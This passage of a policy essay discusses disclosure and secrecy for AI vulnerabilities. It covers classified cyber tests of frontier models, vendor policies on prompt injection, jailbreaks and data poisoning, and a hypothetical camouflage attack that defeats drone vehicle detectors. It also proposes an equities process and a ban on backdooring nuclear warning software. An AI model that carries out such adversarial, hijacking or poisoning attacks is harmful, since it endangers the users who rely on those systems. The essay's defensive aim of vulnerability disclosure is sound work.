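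Not all restraint is harmful, however. Hellman later regretted how he had made his own decision, because during the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of asking what was right. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers with a breakthrough are not neutral judges of whether to publish it. Intelligence agencies are not neutral either, so the 1981 scheme gave people from outside the NSA most of the seats on the appeal committee, though the president's science adviser chose them.

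### A classified test for frontier models

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 extends secrecy to the testing of commercial AI by requiring agencies to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

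*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) states that it does not authorise compulsory licences for publishing or releasing models. It also lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order therefore does not directly restrict robustness research, but its effect depends on what outsiders can learn from the tests.

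The White House discussed its framework with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but decided not to publish it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that the public cannot judge the quality of the tests or see who is helping to design them. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that academic researchers will not know where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. The executive order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress.

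The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a government that collects sensitive details about models and their weaknesses becomes a target for spies. The theft of the NSA's tools in the EternalBlue case illustrates the danger.

Supporters of the secrecy have two main arguments. The first, which Hickok herself acknowledges, is that publishing the tests could show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. The second, made by a columnist for the news site Semafor, is that there is not much to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The columnist thinks the framework mainly gives the government an early look at new capabilities, which it would want to keep private if they were useful for cyberattacks or defence.

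The argument for hiding the test questions is convincing, because developers could also train models to pass them, but it is much weaker for the scores. CAISI has published scores for Chinese models without releasing its hijacking tests, so a government can publish results and still keep the tests secret. If the science of testing is as immature as the columnist suggests, independent researchers have more reason to check the methods.

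Hickok also cited news reports that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI published a joint report with its British counterpart on a Chinese model in July, so any such request did not end all publication. It would be worrying if CAISI kept publishing on foreign models but stopped publishing on American ones, because users would then have public warnings about only some of the models they run.

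### Has open research declined?

Nobody has documented a fall in open publication on adversarial machine learning, and military institutes have continued to publish on it. The US Army Research Laboratory contributed to a 2026 paper on camouflage by Fang and colleagues, and PLA researchers published a study of "soft-kill" attacks in 2024. These examples do not show how much of the military work is published or how much stays secret.

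Counting all papers would be a poor way to detect a decline, because the total could rise even if researchers stopped publishing the attacks that armies care about most. AI tools make papers easier to write, and interest in language models has grown quickly.

A better measure would compare a militarily sensitive topic with a similar civilian one. The following numbers are invented.

| Papers published in a year | Before | After | Change |
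|---|---|---|---|
| All adversarial machine learning | 3,000 | 4,000 | +33% |
| Hiding vehicles from drones | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Fooling road-sign detectors | 100 | 90 | −10% |

Research on both kinds of image attack became less common, but the military topic fell by 30 percentage points more than the civilian one, a difference the total doesn't show. Researchers may have moved to language models, which would explain why both declined. The larger military decline could be due to secrecy, but it could also be due to the end of a large grant or a result that persuaded people the problem was too hard.

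Author affiliations would help to separate these explanations. If defence laboratories published fewer papers while universities without defence money did not, classification or review would be a more likely cause. But authors can leave out a military affiliation, and a laboratory can fund work without appearing on the paper. Some Chinese documents also disappear after publication, as many of the procurement requests that CSET studied did, so a researcher who counted only what is online today could mistake deleted records for work that was never done.

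Another useful measure would be the number of papers individual researchers publish before and after they accept restricted funding. If that number fell by half while similar colleagues' output did not, the funding would probably be responsible. The comparison could still mislead, because people who already want to leave academic research may be more likely to accept such money. Paper counts would also miss changes in content. A researcher might publish as often as before but leave out the code, the trained model or the outdoor test results that others need to repeat an attack.

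The agencies could provide the most direct evidence by publishing how many papers they review each year, how many they delay, change or refuse, and how long they take. Wallerstein, for example, reported that the NSA had objected to two of about 46 papers. Publishing the same figures for SABER would not reveal any secret techniques, but the figures would not include papers that researchers decided not to write.

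## Disclosure rules for AI flaws when states are among the users

Researchers who find a weakness in an AI model have to work out whom to tell, what counts as proof and when to publish. Most never hear from an intelligence agency, but these decisions get harder when governments have military uses for the same weakness.

In a hypothetical case, a university team develops a way to calculate camouflage for vehicles and tests it on eight free vehicle detectors for aerial images. The detectors normally find 95% of trucks, but six of them find fewer than 20% of the camouflaged ones. Forest rangers use such detectors to look for illegal loggers, and ports use them to guard their fences. Several armies probably use the same public parts in their own detectors.

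If the team had found a flaw in ordinary software, it would know roughly what to do. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, list six stages in handling such a flaw:

1. **Discovery:** somebody finds the flaw.
2. **Intake:** the maker receives a report.
3. **Analysis:** the maker checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
4. **Coordination:** the finder and the maker warn others whose products share the flaw and agree on a date for publication.
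5. **Disclosure:** they publish, usually with a number from a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).
6. **Response:** users install the fix or reduce the risk in some other way.

Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University considered, as a thought experiment, what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers too. The numbers matter because the US National Vulnerability Database accepts only numbered flaws, and when federal rules tell agencies to fix all "known" flaws, people usually take that to mean those in the database. A federal agency could therefore run one of the six detectors without any duty to act on the team's discovery.

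### Where the software procedure breaks down

The CVE programme has no strict definition of a flaw. Something counts as a flaw if the product's owner considers it one, and if the owner disagrees, the organisation that assigns the CVE number can use its own judgement. This works for most software because people broadly agree on what a flaw is, such as a stranger being able to read a company's files.

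People expect AI models to make mistakes, so a mistake alone does not prove that anything is wrong. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable. When the paper was written, the CVE catalogue listed only two machine-learning flaws. Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre published a note on the trick that fooled Cylance's antivirus model, but the trick received no CVE number.

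The evidence for a flaw is also statistical, whereas one working exploit is enough to prove a flaw in ordinary software. Suppose a company states that its detector misses 10% of trucks, and a researcher sends it 100 pictures of trucks that the detector missed. If the researcher picked them out of 1,000 truck pictures, the detector is working as the company described. Twenty misses in 100 randomly chosen truck pictures would be much stronger evidence, because a detector with a 10% error rate would do that badly only about once in 500 such tests. The company therefore needs to know how the researcher chose the pictures.

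The university team also has no single maker to notify. One group may have written the detection program, another trained the weights, and a drone company adapted them for its customers. Spring and colleagues compare such weaknesses to flaws in a cryptographic algorithm, which every product that uses the algorithm inherits. When nobody can use a shared standard safely, the CVE programme assigns one number to the standard rather than to each product, which makes it clear that the standard's designers have to repair it. Object detectors have no equivalent body responsible for repairing shared flaws.

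A deadline is hard to set as well. With software, a patch within the usual 90 days shows that the maker has done its job. A drone company could retrain its detector on the team's patterns by then, but that would not fix the underlying weakness. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can also change the model without telling anyone. Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders then can't reproduce the problem.

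Despite these difficulties, Jim Dempsey and Andrew Grotto of Stanford argued in a 2021 working paper for applying cybersecurity disclosure policies to AI, partly because many organisations did not know that their models were vulnerable. A 2023 report on a workshop organised by CSET and Stanford was more cautious, noting that AI flaws are often not the kind that a patch can remove.

### What AI companies accept

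The best evidence on current practice is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the study of 264 AI vendors. Its researchers chose the vendors from lists of products in nine categories of AI, compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for reporting policies on the vendors' websites, on the main platforms for bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and through search engines. They then classified what each policy covered and traced how it had changed.

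Of the companies, 36% had no reporting channel, about 40% paid rewards, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
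| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The university team's camouflage would count as an adversarial example. The 80% acceptance rate is not very encouraging because it comes from only five policies. Only four of the 264 companies explicitly invited reports of this kind.

Eight companies excluded flaws because they wanted clearer evidence of harm, and seven because they considered the behaviour normal for a model. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. OpenAI wrote that problems with a model's safety "cannot be fixed directly", but it accepted reports of them through a separate channel without a reward.

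Google's first reason is sensible when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but it would be a poor reason to reject reports of hijacking or camouflage, which harm someone other than the attacker. That a flaw is hard to fix is also a weak reason to refuse a report, because a warning can still help users.

The study probably makes companies look somewhat less receptive than they are. A policy may cover AI without mentioning it, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor has fixed a hijacking flaw even though its policy does not mention AI. The policies also date from August 2025 or earlier, and companies had been revising them quickly. But when a policy does not mention AI, researchers have to do the work before they learn whether anyone wants it. Among policies that mention AI, 65% include a commitment to a response time or something similar, compared with 31% of the others.

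### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate procedure called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design. The maker would have to publish that intent and scope in a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works.

The maker's stated intent would include measurable promises. In one example, the maker of a malware detector promises to miss no more than 10% of malicious files and flag no more than 0.1% of harmless ones, for each customer with more than 100 devices. The scope would list known weaknesses that the maker can't or won't resolve within a year. A researcher whose report the maker rejected could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the maker's private data without publishing it. Software would store the evidence and automatically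 test later versions of the model, since a flaw can return after retraining.

This would help the university team. If the drone company promised on its card that its detector finds 95% of vehicles, the panel could test the claim with photographs of camouflaged trucks. If the company listed camouflage as a known weakness, it could reject the report, but every ranger and port manager who read the card would already have been warned.

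A company could avoid these disclosure rules by publishing a vague model card. Cattell and colleagues mention that Mistral's card for one of its models was too sparse for the purpose, partly because Mistral expected other companies to build the model into larger systems. Large customers, such as government departments, could refuse to buy models without precise cards.

The proposal has a more serious problem when states are interested in the flaws. To test each new version, the panel would have to store working attacks, many of them on flaws that no maker could fully repair. A foreign intelligence service would want to steal the collection, and the panel's own government might ask to see it. The panel could reduce the risk by leaving each attack with its finder and collecting only the test results, but it would then depend on the finders to run the tests.

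### A discovery that went to the government first

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the mathematics, so many products inherited them and no single company could issue a patch. The same features make flaws in AI models hard to report.

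The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had approached both the NSA and CAISI in private conversations in the summer. The NSA warned the public on 2 December. Its British partner learned of the discovery through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

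Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, restricted access to the findings, and strengthened safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. They took these precautions because the affected algorithms are in use and replacing them takes time. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work.

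Secrecy is useful here because it gives users time to move to a replacement. NIST has approved "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, and the two companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that these standards already protect about 70% of the country's internet traffic. The university team can't offer its users anything similar, because no robust detector exists. A long silence would help those users only if somebody used the time to develop a defence, and developers would need to see the attack to do that.

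The partial announcement also had drawbacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described a confusing process in which people speculated about the missing details. Some feared that criminals would soon be able to break into banks, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. Anthropic had published a separate paper that week on theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum algorithms. Cryptographers could evaluate that work themselves, and the NSA has not announced any plan to abandon the affected algorithm it uses. The published weaknesses were less urgent, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that naming what is affected can calm people as well as alarm them.

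### What happens after an offensive agency knows

The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Its public warning is good evidence that it took the protective job seriously, since an agency that cared only about eavesdropping would have kept quiet. The evidence is stronger because the warning came sooner than the companies expected.

However, the NSA could warn everyone and still use the weaknesses against those who are slow to switch. There is no public evidence that it is doing so, and outsiders cannot check. A general warning to change standards also helps defenders less than a list of affected algorithms, which would let them see which systems to change first. The decision to keep the details secret affected users in Britain, which the British centre is responsible for defending. When journalists asked Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer,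 to explain the secrecy, he replied that the question was "for NSA".

The companies' report also gave the government a reason to seek control over later research. In Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request. The agency was considering security clearances for sensitive research, a "first look" at significant findings, and limits on what paying customers could do with the models. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

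One of the sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, and the gap is the same in cryptography, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

A company that promptly reports a discovery may have to stop the research that produced it. This could make other companies slower to report, or make their scientists avoid the subject. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the government's role, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue" on which officials should decide who sees what. This argument is more persuasive for an attack on the world's encryption than for most flaws in AI models, which do much less damage and which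 many more people can find.

Anthropic and OpenAI also did not give a date for publishing the details, which software researchers normally insist on. Coordinated disclosure gives makers a reason to act because the delay ends whether or not they are ready. Without a date, outsiders cannot easily tell a delay from permanent secrecy.

### What the university team could do

The team has a general technique. Of the techniques a state could keep secret, general ones would expose the most users. The table compares the team's main choices.

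| The team's choice | Who gains most | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Researchers who test defences, and loggers or small armies that could not have developed the method | Users who cannot retrain or add sensors quickly |
| Publish everything after 90 days | Makers and users who receive an early warning | Users the team could not identify |
| Publish the results but keep the code and patterns | Anyone choosing a detector | Users of new defences that nobody has tested against the method |
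| Tell only the makers | Makers that respond, and their customers | Users of old or renamed copies |
| Tell only the team's own government | That country's armed forces | Civilians everywhere, and other countries' forces |

Full publication would help science most, because other researchers could check the result and use the attack to test their own defences. But an illegal logging gang might gain a lot if it could print a finished pattern on a tarpaulin.

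Delaying disclosure gives makers time to prepare, but a longer delay is not always better. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody else will find the method within a year, and about a 16% chance within 90 days. Suppose also that retrained detectors reach 30% of users in the first 90 days and 40% by the end of the year. Waiting the extra nine months would protect only another 10% of users, while the chance of rediscovery would rise from 16% to 50%. A short delay is better with these invented numbers, and the real ones would have to be very different to justify waiting for years.

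Partial publication would let the team name the six detectors and report how often each fails, from what height and in what light. A port manager could then add a thermal camera without learning how to make the camouflage. An attacker would also learn from the announcement that effective camouflage exists, which can make it easier to find. Developers would again be testing their defences against weaker attacks than the best one known.

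Telling makers privately is a useful start, but in this case many of them have no channel for receiving such reports. Telling only a government is the worst choice for civilians, because the armed forces could retrain their drones, paint their trucks and say nothing to the rangers. The team would have no say in whether anyone else was warned. A team in China would have even less freedom if China's rule on software flaws applied to what it found.

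The team would probably do best to combine several of these choices. It could warn the makers and main users on the first day and announce that it will publish the method and failure rates after 90 days. It could leave print-ready patterns out of the publication and give them to developers who show that they maintain a detector. Any warning to a government should go out on the same day with the same deadline, so that no agency gets a long head start.

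Under this plan, the armed forces still get 90 days with the method, and a developer who receives the patterns may pass them on. But an army needs time to paint and test its vehicles, and it would know that its opponents could soon read the same paper. The plan assumes that the team is free to publish, but a team with restricted defence funding might need permission, so it should settle the question before it accepts the money.

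### An equities process for AI models

A careful research team can protect users from the flaws it finds, but not from those a government agency finds and keeps secret. US agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws. One remedy is to extend that process to AI models, with a presumption of disclosure. This proposal is inferred from the existing process, and its rules would have to differ from those for software.

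When reviewing an attack on AI, the board could begin by having its staff run the attack on the 50 most popular civilian detectors. If the attack defeated 30 of them, the board would have direct evidence that its own country's citizens were exposed, whereas with a software flaw it has to estimate how many products contain the faulty code. It would still have to estimate how many people use each detector and judge whether anyone wants to attack the detectors.

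An agency would have to disclose any attack that worked on common civilian models, unless it could show an overriding need to keep it secret. It could more easily keep secret what it knows about a single enemy model. Disclosure would include warnings and advice for users. Each decision to keep an attack secret should expire after perhaps six months, because models change too fast for the current yearly review. The process should also cover attacks that agencies buy, because they could otherwise avoid disclosure by leaving attacks with contractors.

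A presumption of disclosure would benefit the United States even if China disclosed nothing, because American users could protect themselves. The presumption would apply mainly to attacks that also work on American systems, and China may discover those for itself. If China did not follow the same rule, the United States would still give up weapons while China kept its own. This objection is stronger for an attack that exposes only a few civilians and would decide a battle, so the presumption should allow exceptions.

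### Somewhere else to send the report

The December case also suggests separating the agency that receives reports from the one that exploits flaws. CAISI could receive reports about AI models if a rule barred it from passing the details to the NSA's offensive staff before the makers had time to respond. The government is moving in the opposite direction, since Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director decide which models count as the most capable.

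VandeHei raises the main objection, arguing that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis. A new defensive agency might receive an important report and not understand it. This is a serious problem for cryptography, because the NSA employs so many of the government's experts.

Finding expertise is less difficult for AI models. CAISI already tests them for jailbreaks and hijacking, and much of the expertise is in universities and companies. CAISI could also borrow NSA staff for particular cases if they agreed not to use what they learned in offensive work. Such promises are hard to enforce because people cannot forget an idea when they return to their old jobs. Separating the agency from offensive work would therefore work best with a fixed publication date, after which it no longer matters who learned of the flaw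 first.

### Protection for research and for the people who test

Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed, and that the government should preserve open research and responsible disclosure. Industry and independent experts make the same case in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). For AI models, this could mean a rule exempting unclassified basic research from government review unless its funding contract required it from the start.

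Defenders of restrictions reply that a result can be dangerous even if a professor found it without secret information. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian answers that foreign companies would do the work anyway, and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He is probably right about a permanent monopoly, but a government might still gain a year, which is useful while users are replacing their encryption. The case for a temporary limit therefore depends on whether anyone is using the time to install a remedy. A year-long review of the camouflage method would mostly delay the search for one.

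Researchers also need protection from the companies whose models they test. Cattell and colleagues want the law to protect independent AI researchers, as it already partly protects good-faith security researchers. They warn that a company that controls permission to test its models can suppress an embarrassing result by withdrawing permission or threatening to sue.

Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. In the vendor study, 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws included one, compared with 18% of the others. Overall, about one in five of the 264 companies offered one.

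A safe harbour can be limited to people who test with their own accounts, take no customer data and promptly report what they find. Companies may object that criminals would call themselves researchers, but a thief who stole passwords through a hijacked agent would not qualify. A company cannot make promises on a government's behalf, such as waiving export law or declassifying a result, so researchers would need a legal safe harbour as well as a contractual one. Of the policies that mention AI, 38% already restrict who may take part, in some cases because of export controls.

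### Systems that states could agree not to attack

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul warned that deceiving an opponent's AI could cause unintended escalation. The danger would be greatest in software that warns of a nuclear attack or advises commanders on how to respond. If they are right, nuclear powers should agree not to poison such software's data, plant backdoors in it or feed it false signals.

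Such an agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to examine some of the world's most secret computers, and they might still miss a well-made backdoor. The boundary is also unclear, because a satellite that watches for missile launches may help find tanks too. A state that fooled the satellite to hide its tanks could accidentally disrupt the warning system.

Each side would have its own reason to comply, since a false warning could bring a nuclear strike on the country that caused it. A narrow agreement would also be easier to keep. It could allow ordinary camouflage on vehicles but forbid tampering with the warning software, its training data and the data links that supply it.

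States might also tell each other about flaws that could make warning software raise a false alarm. An agency would hesitate to do this, because a specific warning could reveal that it had been inside the other state's network. It could avoid this by publishing the general technique, which each government could test privately on its own software.
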